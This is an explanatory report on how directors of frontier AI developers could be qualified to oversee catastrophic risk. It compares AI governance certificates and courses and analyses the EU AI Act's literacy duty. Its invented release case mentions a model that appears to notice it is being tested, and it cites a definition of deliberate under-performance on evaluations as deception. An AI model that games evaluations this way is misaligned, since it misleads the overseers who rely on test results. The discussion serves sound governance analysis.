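# Defining and certifying AI safety competence for company directors

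## What must a director judge, and what would a qualification certify?

A company's directors are the members of its board. They supervise the executives, approve major decisions and can replace the chief executive. Most do this part-time, often while sitting on other boards. At frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, some of the questions that reach the board concern catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of mass casualties or comparable harm to society. Nobody licenses directors to oversee that risk, and no credential for it is generally accepted. What a credential would have to cover depends on the work directors do, so this section starts with a single decision.

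Suppose that managers want to release a new model and ask the board to approve it. The directors receive a risk report. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), under which the developer of the Claude models manages catastrophic risk, gives a fair idea of what such a report contains. The report includes threat models, which are the specific ways a model could lead to harm, and the results of model evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Its writers also describe the safeguards and how well they work, estimate the remaining risk, and explain why they think the benefits justify it. Criticism from colleagues inside the company is attached.

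The model in this invented case scores below the company's danger threshold for biological weapons, and its safeguards stopped almost every attempt by the company's own testers to bypass them. But in some transcripts the model appears to have noticed it was being tested. One internal expert thinks the testers gave up too early, and the outside reviewers have not finished. The managers concede that the remaining risk is not small. They still favor release, arguing that a competitor will put out something comparable within weeks, so holding back would protect hardly anyone.

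At Anthropic, that last argument would change who decides. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final decision and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. If a comparison with other developers' risks plays a major role in the decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the report.

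### The risks in the report

The most usable definition of catastrophic risk from AI comes from a list in the EU's code for developers of the largest models. Developers can sign the code to help demonstrate that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's law on AI. Its drafters, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, use the Act's term "systemic risk" and specify four such risks that every signatory must assess:

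- **Weapons of mass destruction.** A model makes it much easier for malicious people to develop or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or makes the damage much greater. Accidents count too.
- **Loss of control.** People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence.** A model enables sophisticated attacks on a large scale, including on critical infrastructure, for example by finding software vulnerabilities automatically.
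- **Harmful manipulation.** Someone uses a model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who take high-stakes decisions, through persuasion, deception or personal targeting.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the same four categories. Its definition of "catastrophic" risk includes any risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Anthropic gives no number and reserves "catastrophic" for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. A director who moved from one company's board to the other's would find the same word used for events of very different size.

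The evidence is also much thinner for some of the four than for others. OpenAI calls its approach to harmful manipulation exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may catch it better than tests before release. It also calls most of its tiers for loss of control exploratory and says they may change substantially. So a director who has learned to read a biological-weapons evaluation cannot assume that the tests used in the rest of the report are equally settled.

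### What the director has to do with it

The reassuring result, a score below the threshold, could mean either that the model cannot do the dangerous thing or that the testers failed to get it to. OpenAI treats what a one-time attempt draws out of a model as a lower bound on its abilities, because better tools and techniques may draw out more later. It has sometimes treated a model as past a threshold because it could not rule that out. The transcripts in which the model noticed the test are a worse problem. Samwald and colleagues count it as deception when a model detects an evaluation and deliberately under-performs. Anthropic wants its outside reviewers to know how evaluations can mislead. It also expects that AI systems may at some point do much of the research behind risk assessments, which could make key evidence suspect.

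Directors have to understand that "below the threshold" describes one model under one set of conditions, and to ask how hard the testers tried and what a stronger attempt might have found. They do not have to run any of these tests themselves. This component of competence is **technical understanding**. It requires more than AI literacy, which means understanding AI well enough to use it in an informed way and know its risks. How much more is disputed, but it need not include the ability to do the research.

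A director must also consider evidence that the report leaves out. The obvious example is the outside review, which could easily be missing in practice. When Anthropic commissions such a review, it undertakes to send the report to the reviewers within a week of sending it to the board, and asks for their comments within 30 days. The board may therefore have to consider the report before the comments exist, although Anthropic says it will try to move towards finishing the review first. Anthropic's instructions to the reviewers would also be useful to a director. The reviewers are to judge whether the report contains enough information to assess the risks and whether its reasoning is strong, name the key claims they disagree with, and recommend ways of reducing the risk further.

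To ask such questions usefully, a director needs to understand how organisations handle danger in general: who owns a risk, who checks the owner's work, what happens when a safeguard fails, and how much risk the company decided in advance to accept. This is **risk management**, and a person can learn much of it outside AI. But a frontier developer may lack some of the usual tools. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 developers, and every one got less than 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words like "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition attached. In the invented case, the managers concede that the risk is "not small", but the directors may have no agreed limit to compare it with. They also have no long record of past losses to consult, because this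 is a tail risk, where losses are rare and very large.

The argument about the competitor is harder to handle because it might be correct. Anthropic reasons that if one careful developer stopped while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. But a company with a lot of revenue depending on the release would probably find this argument persuasive whether or not it was true, and the competitor's managers can make the same argument to their own board. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could lower standards across the whole industry. Someone on the board has to be able to explain this to a chief executive who wants to go ahead with the release.

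This ability is called **independence in challenge**, and it has a formal part and a personal part. The formal part concerns duties and conflicts of interest, which an outsider can check on paper. For example, according to Not For Private Gain's *Sept 2026 update* (2026), OpenAI's directors must consider only the company's mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when they make safety and security decisions. (Not For Private Gain is a campaign, and doubts how much the arrangement is worth in practice.) The personal part is whether a formally independent director will keep pressing after the third confident answer, which a register of interests can't show.

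Directors must ultimately decide whether to approve a release, attach conditions to it, delay it or refuse it. At OpenAI, the board's Safety and Security Committee holds this power and can delay a major release until safety concerns are resolved, according to OpenAI's *Paris summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025). The committee has at least used its power to review releases. OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* records that the committee and the board reviewed the safety assessment for the release of o1, an earlier model. The committee's power matters because OpenAI's executives can reject the advice of the company's internal expert group on safety, or decide without it.

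**Judgment**, the last component, means making sound decisions about when to use this power, even when the evidence is incomplete and the experts disagree. More testing would always yield more evidence, so waiting for all of it amounts to refusing. OpenAI describes the finding that a model has crossed a threshold as "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Judgment will also be the hardest component for outsiders to observe. If no disaster follows the board's decision, nobody learns whether a refusal prevented one or whether an approval was wise or lucky.

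Together, the four make up oversight competence, which is the ability to question, weigh and act on what managers and experts report about risk. A director can have any of them without the others. A researcher may see what is wrong with the biological tests but defer to old colleagues, and a former regulator may readily challenge managers but focus on the wrong part of the report. A single pass mark would therefore be a poor way to report the result, because a high score on one component could hide the absence of another. It remains open whether each director needs all four or a board can spread them among its members.

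### How much boards have to do now

The EU code assigns oversight to the "management body". Samwald and colleagues define this as a corporate organ, appointed under national law, with two functions. In its executive function, it sets the organisation's strategy, objectives and direction and runs the business day to day. In its supervisory function, it oversees and monitors the executives' decisions. National law determines whether the same people may do both. This section concerns the competence of people in the supervisory function, whatever their board is called locally.

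A signatory can meet the code's oversight requirement by assigning oversight of systemic risk to a committee of the management body in its supervisory function, such as a risk or audit committee, or to another suitable independent body. A smaller company may assign it to one member of the management body. The measure sets no knowledge requirements for these people, although the code sets qualification criteria for the outside evaluators who test models.

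Few developers' published policies give a board committee such a role. In their December 2025 review, Stelling and colleagues found board-level risk committee oversight at only three of the 12 developers. OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver scored 90% on the criterion. Counting Anthropic as the third is generous, since it scored 25% because its board received reports and approved changes to the policy but had no designated risk committee. The other nine scored 10% or less. The bar was high, though. The matching item in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) is whether the board "has a committee that provides oversight over all decisions involving risk".

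A newer comparison, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), covers nine companies with evidence up to 3 June 2026. Of those, only OpenAI has a framework that names a board committee with the power to reverse a decision.

| Developer | What its public framework provides for board oversight, June 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | A board committee may reverse a decision or require a different course |
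| Anthropic | The board hears of decisions after executives approve a risk report; its explicit approval is necessary in one type of case |
| Meta | The board oversees product and regulatory compliance; its power over releases is unspecified |
| Google DeepMind | No board-level risk or audit committee named |
| xAI | No oversight body named |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, Mistral | No public framework of their own |

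The two counts, three in 12 and later one in nine, do not show a decline because they cover different groups of companies (the later one omits Naver) and different questions. Both also rely largely on what companies publish, and a board may do more or less than its company promises in its framework. Still, at most of these developers, an outsider could not tell from the framework which directors, if any, would have to face the decision in the invented case.

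At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, but the board of a subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited, oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. A qualification aimed only at the better-known committee would miss the directors responsible for that oversight.

### Certificate, certification, licence

For now, companies that want expertise on a board judge candidates by their careers. The OpenAI Foundation, for example, has appointed Paul Christiano, who worked on evaluating frontier models for the US government, to the committee that Zico Kolter chairs. A career like this is a proxy for competence, and may be an excellent one. A formal credential would be an attempt to judge competence better, or at least to let people without famous careers show what they can do. Such credentials come in three strengths.

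A **certificate** is proof that somebody completed a course or passed its examination. It stays true even if the holder forgets the material or the field changes. A **certification** is a body's formal statement that a person meets a standard of competence. The holder usually has to renew it, and the body can withdraw it. A **licence** is legal permission that a person must have to hold the role, as with doctors. A weak certificate mostly wastes its holder's time, but a badly designed licence could keep the best available people off the board. Requiring a licence therefore needs much stronger evidence that its test works.

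A test is **reliable** if it gives the same result when the candidate repeats it or a different assessor marks it. It is **valid** if the result means what its users take it to mean, in this case that the candidate can oversee catastrophic risk. The most demanding form of validity is **predictive validity**, the correlation between test scores and later performance in the role, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A multiple-choice paper on the text of the EU code could be almost perfectly reliable and still predict nothing about how a director votes under pressure. Low reliability, however, limits predictive validity, because in standard test theory a test's correlation with anything else cannot exceed the square root of its reliability. An interview with a reliability of 0.49 could therefore not have a predictive validity above 0.7, and would probably fall well short of it.

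A certifier would have much the same difficulty assessing directors that directors have assessing models. Samwald and colleagues ask that evaluations have "external validity", so that results in the test environment can stand in for a model's behaviour outside it. A director's score would have to stand in for good oversight of disasters, and because these almost never happen, a certifier would have very little evidence to check scores against. Assessors could agree on the right answers to many questions about how evaluations work or who should own a risk, but they will disagree on questions of judgment. Anthropic admits that one party's idea of good risk assessment may be very different from another's.

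A field is preparadigmatic when its members do not yet share basic concepts, methods and standards of success. An examiner in such a field who marks an answer wrong may be correcting an error, or may only be taking one side of a dispute that experts have not settled.

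## What do existing AI certificates and director courses test?

The organisations that sell AI credentials mostly avoid this difficulty by testing what people already agree on, namely laws in force, published standards and the routines of corporate risk management. This makes their exams easier to write and mark. But a director could earn several of these credentials without being asked a question like those in the invented release decision, such as whether the testers gave up too early.

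### Four credentials with exams

IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, awards the Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional (AIGP) certification. Candidates sit a three-hour exam of 100 multiple-choice questions, some with case studies, according to IAPP's *AIGP Study Guide* (2026). The guide includes three sample questions. One is about the primary purpose of an AI impact assessment, and a candidate can choose the right answer ("potential benefits and harms") without ever having weighed benefits against harms. In a harder one, candidates pick three of five things to track once a model is in use. One option is data drift, which means that the data a model now receives have moved away from the data it learned from. These samples can mostly be answered by knowing the standard answer, though three questions are weak evidence about the full exam.

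Multiple-choice questions can test technical understanding. An examiner could present the test results from the invented case and ask which conclusion follows, and most experts would probably accept the same answer, that the score may understate what the model can do. Such questions are less suited to testing whether a director would challenge management independently. A candidate risks nothing by selecting "ask management for more evidence", whereas a director may risk a good deal by saying it to a chief executive who wants to release the model within days.

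The AIGP covers topics related to the decision to release an AI system. One of its four subject areas is the governance of AI development, including the release and monitoring of a system, and another includes the risks to consider when deciding whether to deploy one. IAPP's more detailed outline, version 2.1, which took effect in February 2026, lists "misalignment with objectives" as an example of harm and has one item on general-purpose models, the kind that the EU code covers. In AI safety research, misalignment usually means that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, which is one way that loss of control could happen. But the phrase could also describe a sales chatbot that gives discounts too freely, and AIGP candidates may only need to understand it in that sense.

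ISACA, an association for people who audit, secure and manage information technology, launched a more specialised certification, Advanced in AI Risk (AAIR), in April 2026. The exam has 90 questions. ISACA's *What is covered on the AAIR exam?* assigns 37% of the exam to governance, 21% to the life cycle of AI systems and 42% to running a risk program, which includes choosing controls, monitoring them and responding to incidents. Of the four credentials, AAIR best matches the risk-management component of oversight competence. Its list of tasks includes setting acceptable levels of risk, checking controls against those levels and preparing risk figures for the board. Frontier developers would benefit from people with these skills, given how vague Stelling and colleagues found the developers' risk limits.

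However, most of the tasks are done by people who write reports for a board, while a director has to find the weak point in such a report. Model training, testing and validation is one of four subtopics in the life-cycle part, so about five of the 90 questions would concern it if ISACA spread its questions evenly.

The entry rule also shows that ISACA meant the AAIR exam to add AI to an existing training in risk. According to ISACA's launch announcement, *New AAIR credential equips IT risk professionals to govern, assess and manage*, candidates need experience in IT risk or advisory roles and must already hold one of 25 credentials. ISACA's list for applicants has 27, of which 13 are accountancy titles. So a chartered accountant with advisory experience can sit the exam, but a researcher who has spent ten years testing frontier models can't without first earning one of the listed credentials.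 The rule is reasonable for that exam, but as an entry condition for a frontier developer's board it would shut out some of the best-informed candidates.

Passing the Trusted AI Safety Expert exam does not demonstrate the expertise that the certificate's name implies. Cloud Security Alliance's *Trusted AI Safety Expert (TAISE) Certificate* describes a course and exam that the alliance, an industry body for cloud security, developed with Northeastern University. There are no prerequisites. Candidates answer 60 multiple-choice questions, six for each of ten modules, and need 48 right answers (80%) to pass. Only the seventh module, "Introduction to AI Security and Safety", has safety in its title. A candidate who got all six of its questions wrong and everything else right would score 90%, and could also miss every question from a second module and still pass.

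"Safety" is also a broad term. Schorr (2025), in *Why We're Launching a Trusted AI Safety Knowledge Certification Program*, defines it as ensuring that systems behave ethically, reliably and in line with human values. Schorr's examples of what can go wrong are bias, leaks of sensitive data, and behaviour that is hard to explain or control. Schorr defines security as protecting AI systems from attack and misuse, while the EU code's cyber offence category includes the risk that a model helps people attack others. A good teacher could cover both risks under the same module title.

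Only the last of the four exams is specifically for directors. The National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD), a US membership body, offers the *Effective AI Oversight for Directors Certificate Program* with Carnegie Mellon University. The program has ten online modules and takes 22 hours. The first module is an overview, and the tenth pulls the others together. Five of the rest concern data, digital strategy, infrastructure and the executive in charge of them. The other three cover an introduction to the technology, responsible governance, and security and reliability. Directors then take a final exam, with two attempts included in the fee. NACD describes the result as "competency mastery of AI oversight" but gives no pass mark or sample question alongside that description, so a nominating committee would have little idea how difficult the exam is.

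### Courses for directors without an exam

The best-known business schools sell short residential courses. INSEAD's AI for Boards, held in Fontainebleau, lasts four days and requires at least a year of board experience because it includes role-play, simulations and exchanges with other directors. It aims partly to help boards "challenge management effectively". A role-play in which someone plays an impatient chief executive would exercise independence in challenge much better than a multiple-choice paper. But INSEAD awards its certificate on completion and mentions no exam, so the certificate doesn't show whether a participant asked hard questions or stayed quiet throughout.

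Cambridge Judge Business School's *AI Governance for Boards and CXOs* is a similar course that lasts three days and costs £5,000 plus tax. ("CXOs" are top executives.) Participants leave with a 90-day oversight plan for their own organisation.

The Australian Institute of Company Directors (AICD) runs its course, the *AI Fluency for Directors Sprint*, with the University of Sydney. The university puts the total commitment at 50 hours over about two weeks, including four and a half hours of live sessions. Participants can earn a badge with a final project, in which they consider how ideas from the course might apply to real situations. AICD calls the project optional, so a director can take the whole course without submitting anything. AICD awards 10 professional development points for the course, which suggests that the 50 hours are not directly comparable with NACD's 22.

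According to NACD's *AI Strategy and Governance*, NACD also offers a completion certificate that goes to the board as a whole rather than to individual directors, and one available format is a two-hour workshop. A collective credential makes sense in principle if a board can divide the components of competence among its members, but one awarded after a two-hour workshop would mostly show that the directors attended.

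| Program | Who may enter | Hours | Assessment | Pass mark | Renewal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIGP | Anyone | 30 or more of private study | 100 multiple-choice questions | 300 on a scale of 100 to 500 (2024 handbook) | Every two years |
| AAIR | Holders of an earlier credential with IT risk or advisory experience | About 11 in an optional review course | 90 questions | 450 on a scale of 200 to 800 (a training company's figure) | Yearly fee and coursework |
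| Trusted AI Safety Expert | Anyone | No figure; ten modules | 60 multiple-choice questions | 80% | No requirement given |
| NACD and Carnegie Mellon | No condition given | 22 | Final exam | No figure | No requirement given |
| INSEAD | People with a year on a board | Four days | No exam mentioned | None | No requirement given |
| AICD and Sydney | Mainly non-executive directors | 50 | Optional project | No figure | No requirement given |

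The entry rule and pass mark for the AIGP come from IAPP's *AIGP Candidate Handbook* (2024), and IAPP may have changed them since. The training company is Trainocate, whose *ISACA Advanced in AI Risk (AAIR)* also gives the exam length as two and a half hours. The AIGP and AAIR use scaled scores, which do not convert into a percentage of right answers, so the table doesn't show whether either is harder to pass than the 80% exam.

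Holders of the AIGP and AAIR don't normally have to retake the exam to renew. According to IAPP's *AIGP Exam*, AIGP holders need 20 education credits in each two-year term and must pay a fee. ISACA's *How do I maintain my AAIR?* requires at least 10 hours of continuing education a year and 30 over three years. ISACA audits some holders at random and revokes the certification of those who don't comply. Someone who passed the AIGP in 2024 could still keep it through 2026 without being tested on the models released in between. Both are certifications in section one's terms because they can lapse, but renewal shows only that the holder attended training.

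### Why the programs look like this

Almost all of these programs prepare people to govern the use of AI in ordinary companies. When NACD (2025) announced its certificate with Carnegie Mellon in December 2025, it said that directors lacked the tools to "oversee AI adoption" and that the course drew on the university's program for chief data and AI officers. That origin would explain why so many of the modules are about data. INSEAD likewise describes its subject as overseeing a company's AI strategy.

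Training companies have little commercial reason to write their main courses for the directors who might have to approve the release of a frontier model, because organisations that use AI offer a far larger market. Schorr cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 69% of organisations already used AI products and another 29% planned to. NACD alone has more than 24,000 members. If each of the 12 developers in Stelling and colleagues' review had ten directors, that would make 120 people, equivalent to about half a percent of NACD's membership.

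For the other 99.5%, the choice of topics looks about right. A retailer or hospital group that buys its models from a developer has no biological-weapons evaluation to read. Its directors need to ask who checked the hiring tool for bias, where the customer data went and what happens when the supplier changes the model. Governance Institute of Australia's *AI Essentials for Governance Professionals Course Outline 2026* (2026) has bias, data, transparency and opacity as its core concepts. The course is for people who, among other things, "accept AI-related risk reports". That is ordinary boardroom language, but a director of a frontier developer also has to know when to send one back.

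Some people in the field would say that this difference is smaller than it looks, because good directors can apply the skills they already have. In AICD's *A practical guide to AI fluency for emerging directors*, Nicholas Davis, an industry professor of emerging technology and co-director of the Human Technology Institute, argues that directors do not need an entirely new technical skill set. Boiciuc, quoted in the same article, says they need to know enough "to ask a sharper question and recognise a weak answer".

 

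Technical understanding requires something similar in the invented case. But people learn to recognise weak answers in a particular subject, so a director who has learned to doubt a vague reply about customer data may still be satisfied to hear that a model "scored below the threshold".

### Courses about catastrophic risk

Some courses do cover the most severe risks, and the nonprofit BlueDot Impact runs several of them for free. Its *AGI Strategy* course takes 25 hours. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.) For each of five units, participants spend three hours reading and writing, then two hours discussing the material in a group of about eight led by an AI safety expert. The third unit in BlueDot Impact's published list covers loss of control, authoritarianism and biological misuse, and the fourth includes objections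 to the proposed strategies.

BlueDot Impact's 30-hour course *Technical AI Safety* comes closest to training people to read the invented risk report. It covers evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The course includes an hour and 40 minutes on evaluations, followed by one-hour options on how Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta test their models. A director could usefully spend an afternoon on this material before a board meeting. Participants should already know the basics of how developers train language models, which a two-hour introductory course covers.

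Neither course page mentions an exam. BlueDot Impact calls its documents "course completion certificates", and they carry no grade. The *AI Safety, Ethics and Society Course* requires slightly more, since participants must attend the first phase and submit something from a project.

BlueDot also uses *AGI Strategy* to recruit people into AI safety careers, and aims it at people who doubt that AI developers have a serious plan. A company might reasonably hesitate to require its directors to take the course for that reason, even if the teaching is correct.

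The next table compares the published outlines. The four risks are those in the EU code: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

| Program | The four risks | Reading evaluation results |
|---|---|---|
| AIGP | None by name; "misalignment with objectives" is an example of harm | Testing and assessment in general |
| AAIR | None by name; threats and attacks in general | Testing and validation in general |
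| Trusted AI Safety Expert | None in the module titles | None in the module titles |
| NACD and Carnegie Mellon | None in the module titles | None in the module titles |
| INSEAD | None by name; ethical, societal and regulatory risks | Not mentioned |
| AICD and Sydney | None by name; risks and limits in general | Not mentioned |
| BlueDot, *AGI Strategy* | Loss of control and biological misuse | AI capabilities in general |
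| BlueDot, *Technical AI Safety* | None in the unit titles; AI control among the techniques | A unit on evaluations and developers' tests |

A topic missing from an outline may still come up in the course. NACD's module on security could include an hour on AI-enabled cyberattacks, and an INSEAD professor could build a simulation around a dangerous model. The summary in Cloud Security Alliance's *TAISE Curriculum Overview* (2025) lists governance, life-cycle risks, cloud security, several other subjects "and more". The outlines are better evidence of a course's priorities than of its full content. If an organiser leaves catastrophic risk out of ten module titles, a director who passes has probably not had to study it in depth.

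### Do holders perform better?

There appears to be no published evidence that people with any of these credentials oversee AI risk better than people without them. ISACA bases the AAIR's topics on research and on validation by experts and industry leaders, and IAPP worked with an advisory board on the topics for the AIGP. The Cloud Security Alliance points to an industry award for the best professional certification program. Expert input is useful because an exam on the wrong topics is unlikely to work, but it shows only that experts think the topics belong to the job. It doesn't show whether high scorers do the job better.

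BlueDot cites its alumni's employers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute. This is more tangible evidence, since those organisations presumably hire carefully. But BlueDot looks for promising participants during its courses and introduces them to hiring managers, so the jobs may depend more on who applied and whom they met than on what they learned. Working in research or policy is also quite different from serving on a board.

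AAIR holders would probably handle AI risk better than the average manager, but they might have done just as well without the exam, because ISACA admits only people who already have a professional title and relevant experience. Most of the programs are also too new to have a track record. The AAIR dates from April 2026 and the NACD certificate from December 2025. The AIGP has existed since at least 2024, so IAPP is better placed than most to find out how its holders have done.

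## What does the EU's AI literacy duty require of directors?

Companies and directors buy these certificates voluntarily. The closest thing to a legal requirement is Article 4 of the EU's AI Act, which requires companies to take measures on AI literacy. It applies to providers, which develop AI systems and offer them under their own name, and to deployers, which use AI systems in their work. A frontier developer is usually both. According to *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (Velasco, Pal and Schneider, 2026), a policy brief for the European think tank interface, no other jurisdiction has a binding AI literacy duty for employers across the whole economy.

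Article 3(56) of the Act defines AI literacy as the "skills, knowledge and understanding" that let people deploy AI systems in an informed way and make them aware of AI's opportunities, risks and possible harms (Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* has the current text). In *AI literacy requirements according to Art. 4 AI Act*, Block, Görlich and colleagues (2025) treat the three nouns as steps: knowledge, then the skill to apply it, then understanding, which they take to mean interpreting information correctly in a specific situation and weighing the consequences. On that reading, understanding comes close to judgment, but the Act sets no test for any of the three.

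### From "ensure" to "support"

The Commission's first draft of the Act had no literacy duty. The Council, which represents the member states, wanted deployers of high-risk systems to ensure competence, and Parliament then added a general duty. *KI-Compliance durch KI-Kompetenz* (Ruttloff, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a German law-journal article, traces this history. From 2 February 2025, companies had to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" (Springlex, *Article 4 AI literacy*, 2024), but nobody defined "sufficient".

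In November 2025 the Commission proposed replacing the direct duty on companies with a duty on itself and member states to encourage them. Parliament rejected this in March 2026 and proposed keeping a duty on companies but wording it in terms of "support". The final text follows Parliament's wording almost exactly, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

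*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), in force since 27 July 2026, now requires companies to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy". Under a new sentence, they need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". The lawmakers explain that a stringent duty did not suit every kind of company and burdened smaller ones in particular. They still call AI literacy a strategic priority, regardless of what the law requires.

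Under the old wording of Article 4, some German legal commentary held that companies had to secure a minimum standard, however vague. A certifier could have tried to define that minimum for directors and build a qualification on it. It's hard to see how anyone could do so now that the new sentence makes explicit that the law sets no level for any individual.

### Does the duty cover directors?

Article 4 covers a company's "staff" and any "other persons" who operate or use AI systems for the company. It does not mention directors, and EU law does not define "staff".

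One option is to interpret "staff" using the EU's general concept of a worker, which depends mainly on whether a person takes instructions. An executive who also sits on the board might meet that test. A part-time director who supervises the chief executive probably would not, since the director is supposed to give the instructions. Ruttloff and colleagues explain that somebody who fails the test could still fall under the catch-all "other persons". Block and colleagues read "staff" more broadly, to include freelancers and interns, but a supervisory director does not clearly fit their list either.

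Commentators disagree about when the catch-all applies. Block and colleagues think it requires a contract and independent use of the AI system. Osborne Clarke, a law firm, argues that it depends on organisational control rather than the contract. The European Commission's *AI Literacy*, a set of questions and answers from 2025, describes these people as "broadly under the organisational remit" and gives contractors, service providers and clients as examples. That description fits a board a little awkwardly, since the board supervises the organisation. However, Ruttloff and colleagues cite a classification that includes decision-makers, meaning executives and managers, among the people companies must train.

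Whether the duty covers a director may depend more on how they use AI than on their job title. The Commission says the duty concerns anyone in the organisation "directly dealing with an AI system", and that it applies even when employees use ChatGPT to write advertisements. So there is a good case that Article 4 applies to a director who has a chatbot summarise the risk report, because they are using an AI system for the company. But a director who reads the report on paper and votes on the model's release is neither operating nor using the model. The duty would then cover summarising the report but not deciding on the release, which is surely backwards if the aim is competent oversight.

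A developer could raise two further objections. Article 4 mentions AI systems, not the models inside them, and lawyers disagree about whether the omission was a drafting slip. The omission makes little practical difference to a company that also sells a chatbot built on its model, because the chatbot is a system. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a product goes on the market, the stage the invented risk report describes. But the board's vote would put the model on the market, so a developer probably couldn't rely on the exemption for the whole decision.

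The cautious course for a company is to include its directors. That costs little, because so little is necessary to comply.

### What a company has to show

The European Commission told companies in 2025 that "there is no need for a certificate". They can keep an internal record of training or other guidance, and they do not have to measure what employees know. At a minimum, the Commission wanted companies to make sure people broadly understand what AI is, how it works, which systems the organisation uses, and what the opportunities and dangers are. Companies should then adapt the training to their own role, the risks of their systems and what people already know. A degree or experience in AI development would normally be enough, but the company should still ask whether the person knows the risks of its particular systems.

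This guidance predates the amendment, but the German regulator's advice on the new text is similar. In *AI literacy*, the Bundesnetzagentur confirms that companies need neither standardised training nor outside certification. It recommends keeping good records, because a lack of literacy can count as a breach of a duty of care, especially if harm results. Ruttloff and colleagues, writing before the amendment, add that missing training could in some cases put a company's leaders in breach of their duty of supervision under German law. In that respect, directors are more clearly responsible for other people's AI literacy than for their own.

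National market surveillance authorities, which police compliance with product rules, have been able to enforce Article 4 since August 2026. The Act sets no specific fine for breaching it, as Data Protection Report's *AI literacy* (2025) points out, but member states may add one. The German government's bill of February 2026 did not explicitly add one. An Irish regulator has said publicly that Article 4 would not be enforced as a standalone matter, according to Ropes & Gray's *Five takeaways from the EU Commission's AI literacy Q&As*.

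In 2025 the Commission said that its AI Office would not enforce Article 4, but the amendment may have changed that for frontier developers. Under the new Article 75, the AI Office alone supervises most systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model, which would include a developer's own chatbot. It can fine such a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for infringing any applicable provision of the Act. Read literally, that includes Article 4, although neither Cuatrecasas nor Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) mentions literacy when describing the new powers. A company that gives its people some relevant training and records it would still be difficult to fine.

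### A stricter rule for other people

Article 26(2) of the Act requires a deployer of a high-risk system to assign human oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. "High-risk" is a legal category that depends mainly on what a system is for. Hiring and credit scoring are typical uses that qualify.

The amendment kept this rule but postponed it. For the uses the Act lists, such as hiring, it now starts on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, it starts on 2 August 2028.

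| | Article 4, original | Article 4, amended | Article 26(2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Providers and deployers | Providers and deployers | Deployers of high-risk systems |
| Whose competence | Staff and others dealing with AI systems for the company | The same people | Those who oversee the system |
| What the company must do | Take measures to ensure literacy, to its best extent | Take measures to support literacy | Assign people with competence, training and authority |
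| Level for each person | "Sufficient", undefined | None | Whatever that system makes necessary |
| Applies from | 2 February 2025 | 27 July 2026 | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

Article 26(2) requires overseers to have both competence and authority, so a company could run excellent courses and still break the law by choosing someone who lacks either. This suits oversight better than a training duty does, because an overseer who spots a problem also needs the power to stop the system. But the rule covers the person supervising a particular system in use, not a board deciding whether to release a general-purpose model. From December 2027, a bank will need someone demonstrably competent to oversee its credit-scoring tool, while a frontier developer's directors will face no equivalent test under Article 26(2) or the literacy duty. The Act also sets expertise requirements for the scientific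 panel that advises the AI Office, but none for directors.

### What it would tell you about the director

If the developer in the invented release decision has complied fully with Article 4 and also trained its directors, each director has probably heard that models can produce false statements, that the company is a provider with legal obligations, and that its products carry certain risks. This knowledge is useful, because a director who didn't know that a model can give a confident wrong answer would struggle with the first page of the risk report.

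General AI literacy doesn't extend to finding the weak points in evaluation results. A training record also wouldn't show anything about a director's risk management, judgment or independence when challenging others.

A conscientious developer could do far more. Article 4 requires companies to take account of context, which here includes biological weapons and loss of control, so the developer might spend several days taking its directors through old risk reports. That would comply with Article 4, but a competitor that showed its directors a short video with a few slides on the company's products would very likely comply too. An outsider who learns only that both companies comply can't tell which board was trained more thoroughly.

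Velasco and colleagues propose to make literacy more specific by sorting people into three cumulative tiers. Everyone gets a baseline, people who must use AI systems in their jobs learn how those systems fail, and people who operate or oversee high-risk systems need a documented assessment of competence at least once a year or when the system changes. A person's tier depends on how much and how consequentially they interact with AI, not on seniority. This is sensible for a workforce, but a director who rarely uses AI would seem to belong in the bottom tier, where a record of awareness training is enough, even when that director votes on the release of a frontier model. The proposal would need a further tier for people who rarely use AI but make consequential decisions about it.

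### Does literacy training work?

In the same policy brief, Velasco and colleagues conclude that no published evidence shows any AI literacy program, public or private, doing what Article 4 requires. They suggest three reasons. Companies mostly train people to be productive with AI, whereas the law is about whether they recognise failures and harm. Nobody accredits the courses, so sellers have a strong incentive to offer ones that look compliant. And there is no validated way to measure the result. A 2024 review they cite found that the existing tests were built for students and the general public, and that few had gone beyond basic validity checks.

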